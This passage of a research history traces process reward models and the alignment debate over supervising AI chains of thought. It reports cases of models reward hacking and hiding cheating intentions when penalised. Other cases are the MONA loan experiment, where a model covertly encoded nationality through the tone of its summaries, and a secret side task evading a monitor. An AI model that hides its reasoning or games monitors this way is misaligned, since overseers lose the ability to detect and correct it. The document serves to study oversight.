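Accuracy was ten points higher with process rewards, a difference of about 130 of the 1,319 problems. According to the abstract, process rewards also improved reasoning, but in the results the model trained only on them had the least valid reasoning, and its solutions rambled and contradicted themselves. Matching individual calculations evidently did not produce a coherent argument. Mixing in a little outcome reward gave the most valid reasoning, though with only 45 questions, the gap between 60% and 40% is nine solutions. Results from a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems are also a poor guide to how a large reasoning model would respond.

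### What "process reward" has come to mean

By 2026 the term "process reward" covered almost any score given before the end of a solution. In the survey by Zheng and colleagues, implicit PRMs include a method that guesses step labels from the final answer, one that derives them from a reference solution, and one in which a model scores its own reasoning. A process reward is now most often an estimate of how much a step helps to reach a rewarded result, whereas Lightman and colleagues used the term for a person's judgment of whether the step was right.

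Only one of the training methods described here, the half-billion-parameter experiment, compared steps with something a person had written, and a program made the comparison. VeriGate's PRM learned from rollouts and a model judge, and the others used outcomes or model probabilities. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate PRMs by the policies they train. That would be a more demanding test than ranking finished solutions, but if the policies are graded on final answers, it would again favour PRMs that lead to right answers over PRMs that recognise sound steps.

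The largest developers have disclosed little use of step rewards. In February 2025 Cui and colleagues observed that leading models relied mainly on checkable outcomes and had shown no "meaningful progress with dense rewards", citing DeepSeek's and Moonshot's reports. OpenAI did not disclose what it rewarded when training o1, and DeepSeek and NVIDIA later trained their proof-writing models on judgments of whole proofs. The published gains from training with step rewards come almost entirely from models with seven billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear whether a leading developer would benefit from adding them.

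## 2023 to 2026: the argument among alignment researchers

OpenAI presented PRM800K as a step towards safer training, but alignment researchers never fully agreed that it was one. By 2026 the usual safety advice had almost reversed, and developers were supposed to avoid rewarding or penalising the chain of thought for how it looks, so that people could keep reading it for signs of misbehaviour. Some of the dispute was about correctness labels and some about approval-based feedback, but participants often called both "process-based".

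### Early objections

When the PRM800K paper came out, a reader on LessWrong objected that its experiments were about improving or eliciting capabilities and were related to safety only by analogy. The reader found the arguments for a negative alignment tax compelling, but pointed out that nobody had yet used the method to make a system safer. This was a fair description of the experiments, since they graded only final answers.

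Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, raised a more fundamental objection, arguing that developers can have any two of the three things process supervision seems to promise, but not all three: superhuman ability at a task, a transcript that records how the model actually did it, and a transcript that people can understand. The reason is that a short text in human terms can't express everything a superhuman system computes. In chess, for example, an endgame table lists the best move in every position with only a few pieces left. No short explanation covers all those moves, and grandmasters choose wrong moves more often than they would if they had the right concepts. Gwern therefore expected a model trained on human-approved steps to do well up to about human level, and then to face this trade-off.

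Another reader replied that developers could give up superhuman ability for a while, since a readable and faithful system at human level could do a lot of safety research. Gwern's argument is also weaker for mathematics than for chess endgames. A proof that no person could have found may still consist of lines that a person can check, even if nobody can say why the model tried them.

Gwern also warned that process supervision does not rule out steganography, the hiding of information in innocent-looking text. In April 2026 Anthropic described a test for this on its model Claude Mythos Preview. When researchers replaced the model's reasoning with a paraphrase, the model solved mathematics problems just as well, so it was not relying on a code in the exact wording. But Anthropic had little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning, because earlier studies had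 found many cases where models left out important and unflattering information. This is close to one of Gwern's combinations, a capable model with a readable but incomplete transcript.

Byrnes objected to approval-based feedback, in which an overseer judges each proposed action before it is carried out. He agreed that this would avoid accidentally rewarding an AI for small, unnoticed acts of power-seeking. But he forecast a very large alignment tax for highly capable systems, "potentially infinite" in the sense that an AI trained this way might achieve nothing significant.

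In one of his examples, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. The AI is optimising only for the overseer's rating of this step. To train it well, the overseer would have to recognise the question as better than thousands of similar ones, which might take nearly as much work as designing the aeroplane. The AI might also ask for information it already has, because the overseer cannot see what the AI is unsure about. The AI also could not learn to act for reasons that no overseer understands, as the Go program AlphaGo did when it played a famous move that experts first took for a blunder.

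Byrnes tied this forecast to a particular design for future AI and thought the tax might be zero or negative for 2023 models, so his argument is compatible with OpenAI's result. A labeller can judge a line of algebra without the months of background needed to judge a question about bolts.

### Should safety researchers publish methods that raise scores?

OpenAI hoped that good results would spread a safer method, but good results can also speed up AI development in general, a side effect that Hendrycks and Mazeika call a capabilities externality. If developers adopt a method for its scores, they will keep the parts that raise scores and drop the rest, and more capable systems will arrive sooner without being any safer. The history of step labels partly supports this, since many developers kept the step scores but replaced the human judgements with rollouts.

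However, explicit complaints that PRM800K or o1 was a capabilities externality are hard to find. The LessWrong reader said that the experiments were about capabilities, but did not say that OpenAI should have withheld them. The fuller argument over publishing was about language model agents, a related subject.

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) argued for openness about what language model agents can and can't do, even if it attracted more investment. He thought agents that work through steps people understand are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. A person would rate each step highly, and people can more easily tell what the whole system is doing and intervene. He also thought that if several weaker models working in readable steps can do the job of one stronger model, society reaches a given level of ability with less hidden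 computation.

Christiano also argued that if developers neglect agents now, easy improvements will pile up, and a later rush of investment could produce a sudden jump in ability. He guessed that gaining one day of progress now through better agents would slow progress by half a day later, because somebody would already have made the easy improvements. He also guessed that a day is worth about twice as much for technical safety work once AI systems are very powerful. On these figures, the half day gained later is worth as much to safety work as the day lost now. He thought the later time might be worth even more for policy, but his estimates of the later slowdown ranged from none to 0.9 days for each day gained now.

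This is weaker support for accelerating readable reasoning than it may seem. Christiano tentatively guessed that better agents would be good on balance, but he was hesitant about speeding them up deliberately and strongly discouraged anyone from doing so as a way to improve safety. He was much more confident about sharing information on capabilities, where his "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times the downsides. A paper like OpenAI's, which introduces a better method and releases the data for it, falls somewhere between deliberately speeding up agents and sharing information about capabilities.

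A critic replied that the safety benefit depended on how developers built agents. The critic expected developers to train them end to end on complicated tasks, which would produce nothing easy to audit, and predicted that chains of thought would become less faithful as models improved. Christiano guessed that end-to-end optimisation would make at most a marginal difference to performance. R1-Zero's gains from outcome-based reinforcement learning proved that guess wrong. But he also bet that the advantage of using a chain of thought would grow, and it was still large in 2026, when Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could handle much longer mathematics problems if it wrote out its reasoning.

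The kind of training that safety researchers had distrusted produced mostly readable reasoning. It also produced plenty of reward hacking, but the models' chains of thought often described it explicitly. Researchers now had an unplanned source of evidence about models' intentions, and they began to worry about losing it.

### Correcting a step and penalising a thought

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported that penalising a model for bad thoughts, such as a stated intention to cheat, can teach it to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites this work as evidence that developers could easily lose the ability to monitor reasoning.

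A calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose a programming agent earns 1 point when its program passes the tests, and loses 0.4 points if a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its chain of thought. Honest attempts pass 30% of the time, and cheating always passes.

| What the agent does | Average reward for passing | Penalty | Total |
|--|--|--|--|
| Tries to solve the problem honestly | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
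| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Without the penalty, open and silent cheating earn the same. With it, the agent earns the most by cheating silently. Raising the penalty to 0.9 would make open cheating earn less than honest work, but silent cheating would still earn the most, because the penalty applies only to the sentence that reveals the cheating and leaves the reward for cheating in place.

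Correcting an arithmetic step usually works differently. If a solution contains the line −12 + 2 = −14, leaving it out does not help the model, because the mistake will normally still lead to a wrong answer. The easiest way to satisfy both the step score and the answer check is to do the arithmetic correctly. The two kinds of feedback therefore reward the same behavior, as Uesato and colleagues had observed of mathematics in general.

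The distinction no longer holds when a model can get the right answer without sound reasoning. Suppose it writes, "These problems usually have whole-number answers, so I'll try 7." A PRM would be right to score this step low because it is poor mathematics, but a reader can also see from it that the model is guessing. If such guesses are often correct, training could teach the model to keep guessing and write a plausible derivation to go with the answer. The PRM's scores would rise while the transcript became a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer. Process supervision is therefore riskiest for monitoring in the cases that motivated it, where a correct answer can hide bad reasoning.

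How much this matters depends on what the model needs its reasoning for. On a hard problem, a model has to write out most of its intermediate results to make progress, so it can't easily replace them with text that doesn't help solve the problem. But it can form an intention to cheat in a few words, and may not need to write anything at all.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives the argument for not training the chain of thought directly. According to the paper, reinforcement learning teaches a model that its chain of thought is "a private space" where nothing it writes will be punished. Training still selects for reasoning that leads to high-reward answers, so the text should contain the thinking that the model actually uses. In 2023 OpenAI had wanted to reward reasoning that people endorsed, but it now wanted reasoning that the model had not been trained to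 make acceptable.

### Had there been a consensus?

The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) made this concern prominent. It called the readable reasoning of current models a new but fragile opportunity, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect that reasoning. It also acknowledged that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour.

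In the discussion on LessWrong, one commenter recalled that the safety community had agreed a couple of years earlier that process-based reinforcement learning was preferable to outcome-based. The commenter quoted DeepMind's 2022 study, the PRM800K paper and Anthropic's 2023 statement, and gave three reasons why the idea had lost support: outcome-based training worked better, it had not yet made reasoning opaque, and the reward hacking it caused was visible in the chain of thought. The commenter was pessimistic about the new proposal, arguing that developers had abandoned one safety-motivated rule as soon as that became useful and would probably abandon "don't optimize against the chain of thought" just as quickly.

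Rohin Shah, the senior author of MONA, remembered it differently. He said many people at OpenAI had explicitly preferred outcome-based training for safety reasons, because they did not want to put optimisation pressure on the chain of thought. He recalled perhaps five to ten people at Google DeepMind, out of thousands of employees, who favoured process-based training on safety grounds. He did not know what had happened at Anthropic, but would have been surprised if the idea was central there. Another participant agreed that some safety researchers had tried to hold the line and most had not. This participant thought monitorability already had wider support.

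The two accounts can be reconciled. The commenter was right about what the organisations had published, while Shah was describing what he remembered people wanting. These can differ because a passage in a paper needs only its authors' support. Shah's account doesn't establish when people held this view, though. He recalled arguing the point with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, but not whether that was before or after Kokotajlo left the company. If OpenAI's researchers held the view before they trained o1, safety concerns may have counted against step rewards there. If they adopted it afterwards, they may have used it to justify a choice they had already made on performance grounds.

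Shah also thought the commenter had made the wrong distinction. He had no objection to outcome rewards for short tasks whose results a program can check, which include nearly all the mathematical tasks in this history. He cared about long tasks with vague goals, and in 2025 he considered it an open question how developers would train models for them.

### MONA and the approval-based programme

Shah described MONA as the most direct experimental work on the safety idea behind process-based training. MONA keeps the approval-based version of that idea and is meant to stop an AI from learning plans that nobody understands well enough to forbid.

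Farquhar and colleagues tested whether this could prevent a model from hiding its reasoning. They had a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash assess invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. It then accepted or rejected the application after reading only the rewritten text. The researchers designed the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A model could therefore score best by hiding the nationality in the rewritten text.

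Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. The tone of its summaries conveyed that information. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, a nationality the data favoured, the summary praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When it described her as English, the summary warned that the same figures left very little disposable income. To confirm the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality, and the model's performance dropped sharply.

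With MONA, the rewards were the same, but the reward for the final decision no longer reinforced how the model had written the summary, so training gave the model no incentive to send itself a coded message. The model scored about as well as possible without using the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

In one run, the researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's reward by mistake, so the model received more reward for mentioning nationality. It still did not mention nationality, and still encoded it in the tone. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The concealment in this experiment therefore came from the outcome reward acting on an existing habit, not from the monitor's penalty. Avoiding penalties on the chain of thought does not remove every pressure on a model to conceal things.

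Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA trades some performance for safety. A model trained this way will, almost by definition, earn less reward than one trained ordinarily, and would be unlikely to discover anything like AlphaGo's surprising move. Byrnes had forecast this loss of performance, though Farquhar and colleagues expect that MONA could still allow superhuman performance. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited, and advised developers to improve monitoring first. MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as flattering a user or writing a program that just returns the answers the tests expect. And because it only removes an incentive, a model could still pursue a harmful plan it had learned elsewhere.

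In a later forum discussion, one participant suggested combining the two safety ideas. At each step, a model would think privately, without any reward for its thoughts, and then submit a proposal for an overseer to judge. Training would reinforce each step separately, as in MONA, and a monitor would check the private reasoning for attempts to deceive the overseer. This would let developers supervise a process without training the text they rely on for monitoring. The overseer would judge proposals rather than label every line of a chain of thought, as in PRM800K.

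### Rules and accidents in 2026

In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, recommended norms to address this concern. It said developers should, "all else equal", prefer not to train chains of thought to look nice, and prefer designs in which a model has to write out long sequences of thought. It also recommended publishing tests of monitorability. It declined to recommend showing users the raw reasoning, because public scrutiny might push developers to tidy it up.

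The Forum made an explicit exception for process supervision. It noted that the method might improve safety but might also require training the chain of thought, and allowed that future research could justify overriding the safety norm even if monitoring became worse. This endorsement is much more tentative than those of 2023.

Even companies that wanted to follow the norm found it difficult. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it did not train against monitors that read chains of thought, with two exceptions for Mythos Preview. It had filtered some early training examples using a method with access to earlier models' reasoning. A technical error had also given the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, all in office work, computer use and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error had affected Claude Opus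 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed Mythos Preview, but thought it might have made the model better at reasoning opaquely or keeping secrets. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate in runs with long chains of thought had risen from about 0% to 3.8%. That rate is still low, and Anthropic could not say whether the error caused the rise.

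The AI safety organisation Redwood Research was more critical. Its *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that this was at least the second independent error of its kind, and suggests that reading 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have revealed it. If 8% of episodes were affected, a reader who knew what to look for would have had about a one in 4,000 chance (0.92¹⁰⁰) of finding none of them in 100 random samples. Redwood Research did not think the models were dangerous enough for the error to matter much by itself, and accepted that Anthropic relied little on monitorability in its safety case. It worried that similar carelessness could be catastrophic with more powerful systems.

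The same post praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its chains of thought free of such pressure. OpenAI then disclosed an accident of its own. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI had built a system to detect such errors and found that models grading some of its training episodes could read the reasoning. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that this had probably done little harm, because access to the reasoning had no measurable effect on the grades and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant.

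Redwood Research mostly agreed, but explained what such evidence could miss. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader gave it lower grades only in those episodes. That would be about 15 episodes in every million, too few to change the average grades, but in a very large training run it might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the wish. The reviewer put the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%. The reviewer also warned against focusing too much on direct training of the chain of thought, because rewards for a model's visible answers can change its hidden reasoning too, and new models can inherit habits from the older models whose output they learn from.

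These disclosures matter for process supervision because developers described grading the chain of thought as an error, whereas in 2023 it had been the aim. The 2026 graders were not checking algebra line by line, so the incidents are weak evidence about whether correctness labels would do the same damage. Still, a company with these rules would need a special reason to use a PRM on its main model's reasoning.

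### Is the reasoning becoming harder to monitor?

At the end of 2025 the policy of leaving chains of thought alone seemed to be working. OpenAI tested monitorability in 24 environments and found that reading a model's reasoning was almost always much more effective than watching only its actions and answers. Reinforcement learning had not meaningfully reduced monitorability in two of OpenAI's large training runs. A smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computation, which OpenAI called a "monitorability tax". *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) released most of the test data so that others could make the same measurements.

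The outlook had worsened by September, when safety researchers said that OpenAI's model Astra reasoned less in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 position paper that asked developers to report such changes.

Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-wrote, concluded that models will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up. The researchers measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what their chains of thought contain. Better pretraining and some design changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on other models' output could increase control over the text. Both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability,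 since a model that could hide its reasoning might not do so. Still, the results suggest that models' reasoning may become less readable even if nobody trains against readability. On 2 December, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reported that several of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening in the institute's tests of unreleased models.

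If leaving the text alone is not enough, developers may have to train it after all. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding a chain of thought for how much it tells a reader about the model's output. The measure is mutual information,

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

where C is the chain of thought, Y is the output and H is uncertainty. The reward is high when the output is hard to predict without the reasoning and easy to predict with it. No person labels the steps and no monitor judges them, so the model gets no lesson in what a monitor would miss. The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three.

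This is also feedback on the reasoning process, but it rewards text for being informative rather than for being correct or acceptable. An obvious weakness is that a chain of thought could make the output easy to predict just by stating the answer in advance, without showing why the model chose it.

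## What the papers and teams said they were trying to do

The people who spread process supervision mostly wrote technical papers about solving mathematics problems, while alignment researchers argued about it in essays and forum threads. Six influential papers from 2023 and 2024 give no safety reason for the work in their abstracts or introductions. OpenAI's PRM800K team did make a safety argument, though Lightman said the team's own aim was better reasoning. Stated aims are only partial evidence of why a method spread, and developers' actions once outcome rewards worked better are stronger evidence.

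### Reasons given in six papers

The papers in the table appeared between December 2023 and October 2024. "Absent" means neither the abstract nor the introduction gives safer AI or better human oversight of AI as a reason for the work.

| Paper | Safety or oversight | Main measure | Use of PRM800K |
|--|--|--|--|
| Math-Shepherd | Absent | Right answers on GSM8K and MATH | Labels, for comparison; 500 test problems; best-of-N test |
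| *DeepSeekMath* | Absent | Right answers on English and Chinese mathematics tests | Citation only |
| Luo and colleagues (OmegaPRM) | Absent | Right answers on GSM8K and MATH | Labels, for comparison; division into training and test problems; way of choosing solutions to label |
| Snell and colleagues | Absent | Right answers on MATH for a given amount of computation | Labels, tried and dropped; division of problems; example solutions; grading program |
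| *Generative Verifiers* | Absent | Right answers on word puzzles, GSM8K and MATH | 500 test problems |
| *Rewarding Progress* | Absent | Right answers on MATH, and the computation and samples needed | Format for steps; cites its view of step rewards in order to reject it |

None of the six papers gives safety as a reason, even in passing. But the six were not picked at random, and they are not independent. Four come from teams that included Google researchers, and Aviral Kumar co-wrote three of those. The other two share four authors. Even a random sample of six would prove little. If 40% of all papers on step scores gave a safety reason, such a sample would still include none of them about 5% of the time.

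A different choice of papers would also change the count. Recchia and colleagues wrote *FindTheFlaws* in 2025 mainly to help people oversee AI systems. The six papers in the table are about getting more right answers, and the researchers could have cared about safety without mentioning it in papers on that subject.

The papers' wording suggests that the safety argument was dropped in the seven months between Lightman and colleagues' paper and Peiyi Wang and colleagues' paper. Lightman and colleagues listed "compelling reasons" to favour process supervision, which were that it shows exactly where an error is, is easier for people to interpret, and more directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. They described the last two as advantages for alignment. Wang and colleagues also gave "compelling reasons" for PRMs, starting with the ability to locate errors. Instead of the alignment advantages,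 they wrote that PRMs judge a solution much as people do, since an error in any step makes a wrong result more likely.

Luo and colleagues also kept the point about locating errors, but they wrote that process supervision mitigates "incorrect reasoning". Lightman's team had written that it mitigates "misaligned behavior", by which they meant reaching right answers through incorrect reasoning. Neither of the later teams explained the change, and they may just have been writing for readers who cared about mathematics scores.

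Five of the six teams also described human labelling as an obstacle because it was expensive or could not scale. Luo and colleagues listed "Human supervision is still necessary" among the limitations of OmegaPRM, since people still had to supply the problems and answers. Lightman and colleagues had valued human endorsement, but the later teams treated human involvement mainly as a problem to remove.

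Zhang and colleagues noted in *Generative Verifiers* that people will find it harder to write explanations of errors as models surpass human reasoning, which is close to a central worry of oversight research. They used this as a reason to train on critiques written by a model, but did not discuss how people would then supervise the result. Snell and colleagues hoped that extra computation at test time would lead to "generally self-improving agents" and to a method of improvement that needs less human supervision.

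DeepSeek wanted to close the gap between open models and GPT-4. It tried step rewards in *DeepSeekMath* because a single reward at the end might not be enough for complex mathematics. In its discussion of future work, *DeepSeekMath* cites OpenAI's research on weak-to-strong generalisation, an alignment project about supervising a strong model with a weaker one. DeepSeek wanted to use the approach for a practical purpose, learning from reward signals that are often wrong.

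### What OpenAI's team wanted

In a July 2023 talk at the OpenAI Forum, Lightman said his team, MathGen, was trying to make language models better at hard reasoning problems. One of its core questions was whether such models could ever solve problems that nobody had solved. He said the internet has many lists of things to do in San Francisco but far fewer solutions to hard mathematics problems, and the team wanted to amplify what models had learned from those rarer examples.

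Lightman's reasons for trying step labels were also about performance. Models had learned more about reasoning than the team expected, writing out their steps helped them, and human feedback had proved a powerful way to shape their behaviour. He therefore asked whether feedback on individual steps could "tease out" what a model already knew about mathematics. He brought up alignment only after describing the experiments, just before future work, as a possible implication of the project.

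The order of topics in a talk is weak evidence of the speaker's motives. Some listeners had joined the forum for its mathematics group, and they asked about training data, tutoring, calculators and proofs. A speaker with strong safety motives might have started with mathematics to suit that audience.

Lightman and colleagues raised safety earlier in their paper, describing the alignment advantages in the introduction before any results. Leike, an alignment researcher, was one of the ten authors. The authors thanked Uesato and Hendrycks for feedback. Hendrycks had argued a year earlier that safety researchers should weigh the capabilities their work might add. So safety was part of the paper's purpose. But the abstract stresses the need for "reliable" models and doesn't mention alignment. Reliability appeals to both safety and capabilities researchers, because a model that makes fewer logical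 mistakes is easier to trust and more useful.

In his 2024 interview with Sequoia Capital about o1, Lightman described much the same goal. He called OpenAI's approach "very empirical, data-driven" and said the company pursued a method when the results began to look promising. He also liked that people could read o1's chains of thought. His team had expected process supervision to make reasoning more interpretable, but he did not say whether step feedback had helped make o1's reasoning readable.

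### Who went on to o1 and R1

Eight of the 21 people OpenAI lists as "foundational contributors" to o1 had some connection to PRM800K. Four of them, Cobbe, Kosaraju, Lightman and Sutskever, co-wrote the PRM800K paper. Lightman and colleagues thank the other four in their acknowledgements, Jonathan Gordon and Francis Song for giving feedback, and Giambattista Parascandolo and Daniel Selsam for helping to prepare the mathematical training text.

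Song had also co-written DeepMind's 2022 comparison of process and outcome feedback. Uesato, its first author, is listed in the o1 credits under preparedness evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The credits do not include Leike, but they list Bowen Baker, another PRM800K author, as a contributor and as an internal red-teamer, someone who deliberately tries to make a model misbehave.

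This overlap in people does not show that the method also carried over, and it began before PRM800K. Seven of the 12 people who wrote the 2021 paper on verifiers (Cobbe et al.) have credits on o1, including Jerry Tworek, its overall research lead. The overlap therefore fits a long effort to improve reasoning, in which PRM800K was one project, at least as well as it fits a direct line from step labels to o1.

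DeepSeek has a similar history. Three of Math-Shepherd's authors worked there, and Peiyi Wang contributed to the paper as a DeepSeek intern. Two months later, Wang and three of the other authors, Zhihong Shao, Runxin Xu and Y. Wu, co-wrote *DeepSeekMath*, the source of the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. Shao was later first author of *DeepSeekMath-V2*.

These connections make it unlikely that either company overlooked process supervision. DeepSeek's reasons for dropping PRMs carry more weight because the company had helped develop them. The credits don't show whether OpenAI used PRMs in o1, since people who knew how to train them could also have been the first to see that another method worked better.

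### Would step scores have come anyway?

Research on capabilities was heading towards step scores before OpenAI published its safety argument for them. In his 2023 talk, Lightman began the history of his project with the 2021 verifiers. Cobbe and colleagues trained them only on whether final answers were right, but the verifiers made a prediction after every token, which gave a running score for an unfinished solution. Later groups obtained a similar kind of score from rollouts.

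In June 2022, five months before DeepMind's study, Yifei Li and colleagues presented DiVeRSe, a verifier aimed more directly at reasoning steps, in a paper about making language models better reasoners. According to Peiyi Wang and colleagues, it labels a step automatically by comparing it with the steps of known solutions. One version uses a language model to check whether the step follows from any of the known ones, and another looks for matching numbers.

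Math-Shepherd builds directly on DiVeRSe. Peiyi Wang's team compared its labels with DiVeRSe's, and both papers list a Yifei Li, apparently the same person, as an author. Math-Shepherd's other acknowledged inspiration was tree search from game-playing programs. Lightman and colleagues also cited DiVeRSe, but for its way of combining a verifier's scores with majority voting. They wrote that there was no simple way to automate process supervision, although a rough method already existed for cases where reference solutions were available.

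This history makes it likely that researchers would have developed automatic step scores without any safety argument. OpenAI's accuracy result with PRM800K probably still brought this work forward, though nobody can say by how much. Before May 2023, the best comparison was DeepMind's, in which step labels hardly changed accuracy, so a team interested only in accuracy had little reason to spend heavily on those labels. After PRM800K, both Peiyi Wang and colleagues and Luo and colleagues cited evidence that PRMs outperform ORMs. Other groups echoed OpenAI's title, with *Let's Reward Step by Step* in October 2023 and *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* in November.

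Of everything in PRM800K, the large public collection of human judgements was the least likely to have come from capability research. The judgements were slow and expensive to collect, and researchers who wanted only more right answers had a strong incentive to look for a substitute, as DiVeRSe had already done. The human judgements were also the part of PRM800K that others most readily gave up.

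### Testing the two explanations

If people adopted process supervision mainly for safety, we would expect them to have kept it even when outcome rewards produced better models, at least where the performance loss was small. We would also expect them to have tried to preserve human endorsement of the steps. If they adopted it for accuracy, we would expect them to have switched to whatever labels or rewards produced the most correct answers for the money.

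| What happened | If safety was the reason | If accuracy was the reason |
|--|--|--|
| Researchers replaced human step labels with rollouts | Unexpected, since nobody endorses the steps | Expected, since rollouts cost less and gave similar or better scores |
| DeepSeek and Moonshot trained their reasoning models on results | Unexpected, unless step rewards had come to look unsafe | Expected |
| DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for ranking and search | Expected | Expected |
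| DeepSeek had experts judge proofs, then automated the labels in the last rounds | Only the first part expected | Expected, since proofs have no answer key |

The pursuit of accuracy explains these events better. The work on proofs is especially informative because DeepSeek paid people to judge reasoning only until it had a cheaper substitute.

But the test is seriously complicated by the fact that safety researchers changed their minds. By 2025 many of them wanted developers to avoid applying training pressure to the chain of thought, and Rohin Shah recalled that people at OpenAI had preferred outcome-based training for that reason. A developer who cared a great deal about safety might therefore have dropped step rewards too. Baker's career shows how close the two positions were. He co-wrote the PRM800K paper in 2023, and two years later he was first author of OpenAI's study on the risks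 of penalising bad thoughts.

This complication matters less for DeepSeek and Moonshot. Both published their reasons for avoiding step rewards, and neither included keeping the reasoning readable among them. DeepSeek did care about readability, since it accepted slightly lower performance to keep R1's reasoning in one language.

OpenAI's reasons are less clear because it never disclosed what it rewarded in o1. If it did avoid step rewards, it could have done so for safety, performance or both. Lightman's account of following promising results points towards performance, but he was explaining how he became convinced that o1 would work, not how OpenAI chose its rewards.

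Another motive, which the test doesn't cover, was imitation. After o1 appeared, Qin and colleagues built their reconstruction of it around a step judge because they guessed that OpenAI had used something similar. They wanted better performance, but they relied more on OpenAI's reputation than on measured gains from step rewards. Some of the interest in PRMs in 2024 probably came from the same guess.

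OpenAI's forecast also makes the result harder to interpret. OpenAI had hoped that accuracy alone would be enough to spread the method, and if that were right, we would expect papers to discuss accuracy and never safety, as these six do. The forecast instead failed when researchers found that they could keep the gain in accuracy without the human judgements that were supposed to make the method safer.

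### Paying for the labels, releasing them and using them

The safety argument could have influenced OpenAI's decision to pay for the labels, its decision to publish them, or what other people did with them. The evidence differs for each.

Very little is known about why OpenAI decided to pay for the labels. Lightman and colleagues thank Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, for encouraging them to collect more data, but they don't give his reasons. OpenAI could not yet have known about the negative alignment tax, since it discovered this only by collecting the labels. The older argument that human-endorsed reasoning is safer may have contributed. DeepMind found that process and outcome supervision gave nearly equal accuracy, which would have made the labels a poor investment for a team that wanted only higher scores. This suggests some other motive. However, OpenAI may have started collecting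 before DeepMind published, and it may simply have expected more labels to give a better result. The MathGen team's interest in reasoning would have been enough to justify trying.

The evidence about the release is better, because Lightman and colleagues stated a purpose. They hoped that removing a "significant barrier to entry" would encourage research on the alignment of language models. In a talk at the OpenAI Forum two months later, Lightman gave the more technical aim of helping researchers learn how to build powerful PRMs. The two aims are compatible, and the safety argument may well have made such an expensive dataset easier to publish. But Cobbe and colleagues had already released GSM8K in 2021, so the group was used to sharing data and might have released PRM800K anyway.

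In the six papers, the human labels seem to have had little effect on other teams' work. Three of the teams tried the labels, but none of the three trained its main reward model on them. Snell and colleagues called the labels "largely ineffective" for their models. They still used OpenAI's split of the problems, its program for grading answers and four correct GPT-4 solutions from the dataset, which showed their own model how to write one step per line. At least four of the teams used the 500 test problems. OpenAI's release gave the teams common tools for measuring mathematical ability, and they could use nearly all of it without adopting human judgement as the standard for a good step.

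Some researchers did use the labels for the purpose OpenAI's paper had described. Sun and colleagues' easy-to-hard experiments were about oversight, but OpenAI grants partly funded the work, so it is weak evidence that the safety argument had persuaded people outside the company.
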